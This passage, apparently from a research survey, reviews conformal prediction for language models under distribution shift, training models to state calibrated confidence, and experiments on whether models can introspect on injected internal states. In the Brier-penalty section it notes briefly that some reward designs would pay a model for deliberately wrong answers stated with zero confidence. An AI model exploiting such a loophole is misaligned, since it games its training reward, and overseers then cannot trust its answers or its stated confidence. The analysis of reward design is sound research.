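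This happens easily with text, because almost every prompt is unlike any earlier one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and compute the weights from its output. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the old prompts, which stops a single unusual prompt from making the threshold infinite.

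They tested the method on 16 open models, mostly of the Llama 2 generation. They calibrated on one academic subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models' coverage did so on more than half. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and helped most where coverage had dropped most, though it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Reweighting also requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new setting, and coverage still fell short on some pairs.

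The theoretical guarantee is also weaker. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the coverage lost with fixed weights is at most a weighted sum of distances between the old and new distributions. Lin and colleagues prove a similar limit for weights learned from the prompts. An operator can't calculate either limit without knowing how the true answers score in the new setting. Correia and Louizos partly avoid this difficulty in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). The true answer must be one of the listed options, so its score lies between the options' lowest and highest scores. They use that range to bound the coverage loss, and choose weights that minimise the bound. They tested the method on images and a simple numerical task, not language models.

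Reweighting does not help against social pressure. Hu and Su point out that the questions have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. Including the surrounding conversation in the input would give different weights, but whoever writes the misleading messages can change those messages after the operator has estimated the weights.

Calibrating on conversations with the same pressure did restore 90% coverage, but it enlarged the prediction sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. A system that acts alone only when one option remains would have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before any pressure. The operator would also need to know in advance which conversations will contain pressure.

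### Worst-case thresholds

An operator who can't predict a shift can instead assume a limit on its size. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set a threshold that gives almost exactly the right coverage for any new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one.

The calculation is simplest for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the formula. If a set has coverage *β* on the old distribution and the new one is at most a distance *r* away,

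$$\text{worst-case coverage} = \max(0,\ \beta - r)$$

To guarantee 90% coverage against a shift of 0.05, the operator must calibrate for 95%, which means using the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th. Against a shift of 0.10, the operator must calibrate for 100%, so the prediction set must include every option. The worst thresholds on MMLU-Pro lowered average coverage by 0.39, so the scores for at least one model must have shifted by at least that much, which is too much for any useful threshold of this kind to cover.

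Total variation counts a slight change to every score the same as a large one. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance that distinguishes small changes to many cases from large changes to a few, and show how each widens the prediction set. This helps when scores change only slightly, but in the three-option example the true answer's score rose by 0.17, and adding that to a threshold of 0.90 would again include every option.

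If the operator can list the possible settings, a more practical solution is to compute a threshold for each and use the largest, as Doula and Mühlhäuser did for their 12 settings. On MMLU-Pro this gave an average coverage of 0.92 with sets of 7.5 options, compared with 7.1 for the matching threshold. The sets grew only slightly because low-temperature deployment needs a high threshold anyway. The increase was much larger for Gemma 2 2B on DBpedia-14, where the average set grew from 3.5 to 6.0 of the 14 classes. A high threshold meant for temperature 0.5 would also exclude very little at temperature 2, where the probabilities are more even.

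### When the possible answers cannot be listed

All these methods score every possible answer, which is impossible for free text. Systems usually sample many replies instead, group those with the same meaning and return some of the groups, but they can't return an answer that they never sampled.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, found average coverage of 0.65 against a target of 0.90 over 78 test runs. The tests used open models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote five clarified or reworded versions and answered each one ten times.

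The table shows coverage on three sets of factual questions. In every cell, coverage equals the share of questions whose reference answer matched one of the sampled groups.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.678 |
| PopQA | 0.533 | 0.487 | 0.373 |
| SimpleQA | 0.367 | 0.340 | 0.207 |

The theorem still holds. If the true answer is missing from the samples on 35 of 99 calibration questions, those 35 scores are infinite, and so is the 90th smallest score, which sets the threshold. The set that the theorem requires then contains every possible answer, including those the model never wrote. The system can't return that set, so it returns everything it sampled and misses the coverage target. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee only when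 the user accepts an error rate above the minimum that sampling can achieve.

In Azizi's tests, moving from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B raised the share of questions with a matching answer only from 61% to 66%. Stronger models should do better, but the study did not include any. A classifier that predicted from the question alone whether the samples would include the correct answer also helped somewhat, with coverage of 0.74 on the questions it selected.

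Another approach adds a label to the set that means "the answer may not be here" and counts the set as correct if the label is correct. This raised coverage to 0.92, but the label appeared on 46% of questions and was right only 57% of the time, so the higher coverage is a different and weaker guarantee.

For long answers, conformal methods usually delete doubtful claims instead of returning several answers. In the procedure that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a language model splits each calibration answer into claims, and a scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. The operator finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims from that answer. Suppose a short biography of Selma Lagerlöf says that she was Swedish (0.9), that she won the Nobel Prize in 1911 (0.7) and that she wrote novels (0.6). The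 date is wrong, so the cut-off must be 0.7, which also deletes the true claim about novels. With 99 calibration answers, using the 90th smallest cut-off guarantees that at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim after filtering, provided that the answers are exchangeable.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the filter often deleted everything, or too much for the answer to be useful. They tested the guarantee with several small open models on biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into a search engine. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 instead of the model in use, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Those calibration sets had only about 50 items each, so chance could explain a gap of a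 few points but probably not the largest gaps.

Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also caused coverage to drop sharply. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Coverage still fell below the target when the operator underestimated that share.

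## How accurate is the confidence a model states, and can training improve it?

Without special training, most language models state high confidence in nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. Training can make their stated confidence far more accurate on questions like those in the training data and somewhat more accurate on others, but the models remain badly overconfident about obscure facts. Researchers disagree about whether such models have learned to assess their own knowledge or only to recognize which kinds of question are hard.

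### How to ask for a number

The simplest prompt asks for one answer and one number. Tian and colleagues proposed asking for several guesses with a probability for each in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, went further and asked for a full distribution. The model lists every answer it considers possible, can add "none of the above" on open questions, and must make the probabilities sum to one. For the question about the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature, the three formats might produce:

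- "Grazia Deledda, 95%";
- "Grazia Deledda, 80%; Selma Lagerlöf, 30%", which adds up to 110%;
- "Grazia Deledda, 55%; Selma Lagerlöf, 30%; none of the above, 15%".

The table compares the formats on three multiple-choice tests and two sets of open questions, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Format | Multiple choice: ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC | Open questions: ECE | Open questions: AUROC |
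|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One number | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B | One number | 0.425 | 0.658 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-4B | Two guesses | 0.393 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | Full distribution | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.331 | 0.681 |

For Qwen3-4B, asking for a probability distribution halved the calibration error on multiple choice but hardly improved the ranking. Part of the gain comes from making the probabilities sum to one. When GPT-4.1 no longer had to do this, its calibration error on multiple choice rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Dividing its probabilities by their total in software then cut the error to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make them sum to one itself.

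A model can also express doubt in words. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to express its uncertainty in words and had GPT-4o convert them to percentages. The average calibration error over five datasets was 0.191, compared with 0.277 when Llama wrote the percentages itself. GPT-4o's judgment may have influenced the conversion, but the result suggests that a model's wording can express doubt that its percentages don't reflect.

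Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

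### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the training target for each question as the model's average accuracy on similar questions. Such a target can teach a model which categories are hard, but not how questions within a category differ in difficulty.

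OpenAI reported that GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to training with human feedback, possibly because the reward models give confident replies higher scores. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in Anthropic's models in 2022. Both results concern token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high with a plain prompt. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models remained mostly overconfident across a range of prompting methods.

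Ordinary fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions. The calibration error of its token probabilities was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved.

### Saturation

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) sampled ten responses to each of many mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models mostly stated a few high confidence values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. The paper calls this starting distribution the confidence prior.

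Some studies report better results. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that models were right more than 90% of the time when they stated high confidence on Brazilian university entrance exams. Their less confident answers were less accurate, so the scores carried some information, unlike uniformly high scores on an easy test. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared ways of estimating confidence for seven open models that marked students' work, and stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in all six test conditions. Its error still averaged 0.142 for the larger models and 0.197 for the smaller ones. On ConfidenceBench, most of the closed models from 2025 and 2026 stated confidence that was more informative than a constant value.

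### Why a reward for right answers does not teach doubt

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*, whatever confidence *q* the model states. This reward therefore does not train the model to match *q* to *p*.

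In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and asked the model for its confidence only at test time. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the calibration error was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50, which means that the model stated close to 100% confidence for almost every answer. On six other datasets, its calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after.

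A Brier penalty changes the incentive. The expected penalty for stating *q* is

$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Its derivative is

$$L'(q) = -2p(1-q) + 2(1-p)q = 2(q-p)$$

The average penalty expands to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest at *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.30, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.30 and 0.63 for a report of 0.95.

The penalty alone would have a loophole, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore keep the reward for correctness:

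$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

*y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right. Some other proper scoring rules would not always reward this behavior. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with *p* = 0.30 would earn −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

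### Results of training with a Brier penalty

Li, Wu and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, applies the penalty without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, the method takes its probability $\pi_i$ of writing each number *i* from 0 to 100 and computes the expected penalty:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Fine-tuning then lowers this value directly. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows results before and after training, both for HotpotQA and averaged over four other datasets (trivia, grade-school math, questions that need implicit reasoning steps, and questions that invite common misconceptions).

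| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Both calibration and ranking improved on the new datasets, but unevenly. Llama's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.190 to 0.039, while Qwen's error on mathematics stayed at 0.13. Qwen was also still poorly calibrated on HotpotQA itself. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that an honest report minimises the penalty but not that training will reach that minimum.

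Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the problem, answers, reasons about its uncertainty and states a confidence. Compared with the reward for correctness alone, RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. Over the six other datasets, average calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. A separate classifier trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA but reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the other datasets.

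Calibration was probably easier on HotpotQA because two-thirds of the questions in the experiment had one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. A model can often detect that a fact is missing from the text, which is easier than detecting a gap in its own memory.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so the training target is the share of several sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, the target is whether that answer is correct. The study trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers and compared CALIBER with other methods under the same conditions. The table shows results for the confidence stated after answering.

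| Model | Test | ECE: correctness reward only | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CALIBER | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
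| 30B | GPQA | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

CALIBER had a lower calibration error than RLCR in every row, but its advantage in ranking was modest and did not appear in every row. The mathematics results may slightly overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

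Training on mathematics made the two CALIBER models much less overconfident about facts they did not know, but they were still far from calibrated on SimpleQA, whose questions concern obscure facts. Both models got only about 5% of the questions right, while their calibration errors of 0.296 (7B) and 0.399 (30B) imply that they stated average confidences of about 35% and 45%. A model that always stated 5% would have a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.163 for the 7B model and 0.214 for the 30B model.

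The study also swapped the targets between the two positions to test whether matching them matters. On SimpleQA, this raised the 7B model's calibration error from 0.296 to 0.529 and the 30B model's from 0.399 to 0.536. AUROC changed little and sometimes improved, so the choice of target mostly affected how high the confidence scores were, not how well they ranked the answers.

### Why low numbers are hard to learn

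Reinforcement learning adjusts only what a model tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value and *J* the average reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the gradient for the value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence with probability 0.99 and 30% confidence with probability 0.01. Training's push towards stating 30% is then about 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. A model that almost never states low confidence therefore learns to do so very slowly.

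This fits the results of training Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that ranking did not improve during this training run. However, in its benchmark results, average AUROC on mathematics was 0.719 for the original model and 0.824 after RLCR, so saturation seems to slow learning without stopping it.

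The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model produces 50 answers to each training question. The target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were right, and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 40% were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20. The method then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model is trained to state low confidence as well as high.

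Adding this step before RLCR lowered average calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. Without reinforcement learning, the step nearly halved the original model's calibration error outside mathematics, from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC there fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than before.

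*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that changing the reward cannot fully solve the problem of inaccurate confidence while models write their confidence as text. It found that trained models still gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers. It proposes having the network output confidence directly so that training can adjust the value itself, but the model then no longer states its confidence in its own words.

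All these training experiments used open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Leading developers may use similar rewards, but their published results don't show how much such training contributes to the stated confidence of their current models.

### A preregistered failure

Researchers can try many training recipes and report only the ones that work. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, guarded against this by publishing the plan and success criterion in advance. The study tested Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57.2% were right.

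One experiment sampled ten answers from a model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the training used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. The training failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy falling to 49.6% on 1,000 new questions. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

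Cacioli then dropped the filter, in an unplanned change, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The new model's stated confidence was almost always either 95% or 5%. Of the 498 answers given at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of the 494 given at 5%, 22.3% were right. A control model trained on the same questions with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format.

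The control can't show what the model learned from those targets. Shuffling removes any link between confidence and both the model's knowledge and the difficulty of the question, so a model that had learned only to recognise hard trivia would pass the same test. The result also comes from one small model and a change made after the first attempt had failed. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%.

Two of the paper's comparisons are weaker than they look. It compares the AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for "self-consistency", but the self-consistency score counts how many samples match the answer key, which a deployed system wouldn't have. It also reports that accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training, but training on two thousand trivia questions is unlikely to teach a model that much about other subjects. A more likely explanation is that the trained model wrote its answers in a different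 format, which required a different program to read them.

### Has the model learned to assess itself?

A model can lower its Brier penalty by using any information that predicts its errors, including the topic of the question. System A from the earlier example got every state capital right but only 40% of its citations. It could lower its penalty a lot by stating 100% confidence for every capital and 40% for every citation, without any information about which citations were right.

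Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compared versions of the same model saved at different points in its initial training, using questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. Because both versions answered the same question, its difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The models were Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned at earlier stages to state a confidence from 0 to 9.

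Reusing an early version's confidence for later versions, without looking at their answers, gave an AUROC of about 0.83 on all trivia questions. On the questions selected so that this method would do no better than chance, its AUROC was 0.50. A good AUROC on an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess its own answers.

The fine-tuned confidence did better than chance on the selected questions. On trivia, it was higher for the version with the right answer about 61% to 67% of the time, giving equal weight to cases where the later version was right and cases where it was wrong. So the models had learned more than how difficult the questions were. But an earlier version did about as well (65% to 66%) when it judged the later versions' answers, so much of the success may come from judging whether an answer is plausible, which another model can also do.

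Comparisons between unrelated models support the same conclusion. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. The confidence scores in this study were probabilities of "yes" or "no" rather than written numbers, but ConfTuner gives a similar result for stated confidence. Its trained version of Llama 3.1 8B rated GPT-4o's answers with an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

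In CALIBER, the model's confidence also seems to depend more on the question than on the particular answer. After answering questions outside mathematics, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes go in the right direction but are small, so the model's final confidence was largely set before it began to reason.

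Models without this training show a similar mixture. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models tended to rate their confidence as 5 for famous people and things and 3 for obscure ones. For the obscure ones, confidence was slightly higher when the model knew the particular fact, but knowing it explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge about equally, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama's followed fame more closely than knowledge.

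Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) provide the best evidence that both readings are partly right, in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Each prediction was a number read from the network instead of written text. On questions similar to the training data, the prediction followed actual accuracy. On less familiar questions, it followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the model favoured one option and 0.81 with its accuracy.

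The models had apparently learned how well they performed on familiar material, and also a more general ability to judge how settled their answers were. This general ability appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, but it fails on errors that a model makes consistently. On four-option medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although it reliably chose the wrong option on many of them.

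## Does stated confidence reflect the model's internal state?

Stated confidence partly reflects the model's internal state, at least in the open models whose internals researchers have examined. Activations that form just after the answer help determine the confidence that the model later states. But the stated number can differ widely from an estimate of accuracy based on the model's activations, and a model predicts its own errors little or no better than other models can predict them.

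### Accuracy and cause

A model's stated confidence can be accurate without being caused by the internal state it describes. For example, the model described earlier states 40% confidence for every citation. That number reflects how hard citations look to any observer, and the model would give the same number whether or not it had learned a particular citation.

Stated confidence can also reflect a model's internal state and still be inaccurate. Suppose an internal signal tracks the model's chance of being right, and the model always states a confidence 30 percentage points above that signal. The signal determines the stated confidence, but the stated confidence is always too high.

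A model's stated confidence can also accurately describe its internal state when its answer is wrong. If a model's activations strongly favour the incorrect answer "Grazia Deledda" for the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature, a stated confidence of 95% may describe that state correctly. Calibration tests compare stated confidence with how often answers are correct, so they don't measure whether it matches the model's internal state.

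### Rival definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They illustrate it with two older Gemini models. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.5 how it had written a poem about elephants, it described picturing the animals and reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have read anything aloud, so it was most likely imitating human writers. Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly inferred from its own predictable replies that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the replies on which the model based its report.

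Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone whose temperature was taken while they slept can wake, read the thermometer and correctly report a fever without introspecting. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process available to an outsider that uses no more computation.

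Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state's influence on the report must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state by reading its own output. The report must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers that it is in a certain state instead of just translating the state into words. A model that says "I am thinking about love" only because someone has stimulated its representation of the word "love" would fail the last criterion.

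| Report | Causal link | Privileged access | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% confidence, because such questions look hard to anyone | No | No | No |
| A low temperature, inferred from the model's own text | Yes | No | No, because the model relies on its output |
| An artificially planted concept, noticed before the model writes about it | Yes | Probably | Three met, with only indirect evidence for the fourth |

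### Predicting one's own behaviour

Most introspection experiments concern states other than confidence in an answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match.

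The models needed training to predict their own behavior. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4% after training. The models failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then extract the requested property from it. Doing this perfectly would not require the model to detect whether the reply is false.

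*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how ordinary training can produce a similar ability. After Qwen3-8B was trained to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words, it could also answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which were not in the training data. Training had linked each prompt to a word, and the model could apparently use that link both to reply to the prompt and to predict the first word of its reply. An outsider might not know the link, but using it doesn't require the model to monitor its current state.

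Song and colleagues found no privileged access to temperature in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models that read the same sentences.

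Temperature is an unfavourable test, however, because the system applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the text. An earlier study led by Song, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, is a better comparison for confidence. Models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements tracked their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

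### Planted concepts

Lindsey tested whether an internal state causes a report by changing the state directly. For one concept, he recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

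Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at a suitable strength and location. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that other details in their reports, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, may have been invented. In another experiment, which did not ask the model to introspect, the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" in the model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended.

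*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly reproduced the detection result in open models from the Qwen and Llama families, but the models often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Injection can also make a model more likely to answer yes. In 16.3% of coherent trials in one setting, Qwen answered yes to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting a cow. In every layer tested, yes-rates were lower for the absurd questions than for the real one, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

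Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer "the text was manipulated", neither could reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its activations.

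In a harder test from September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was identical in every case, and only the first token of the reply counted.

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing was injected |
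|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random changes of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the change can't explain the success. These figures overstate performance on an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

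Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A set of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. Redirecting the router heads' attention to another token tended to change the position the model named.

A manipulated prompt cannot explain these results, because the text never changed. Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of that state. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, without representing them as its own state. The gate heads might work like such a rule. The remaining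 disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as introspection. These models can sometimes report an artificial internal change, but this doesn't show that they can report how sure they are of an answer.

### When the input gives the answer away

The sceptical argument is stronger against experiments that train or prompt models to predict labels derived from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B example sentences with such labels, and the model learned to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well using only the input words. When they chose labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

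They found the same problem when a prompt contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its activations favoured the learned answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57% respectively.

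These results show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that they did. The classifiers may also have had an easier task, since they could be trained on up to 450 examples, while the models had 30 in their prompts.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the textual clues from a related task that tests whether models can control their activations. Four Llama and Qwen models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score computed from their activations. Their goal was to raise the score without being told what it measured. The effects were small and inconsistent, and in the paper's main example the activations drifted in the same direction even when the scores were random. The experiment tested control, so it doesn't rule out that the models could report states they couldn't change.

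### Reports that share a mechanism with behaviour

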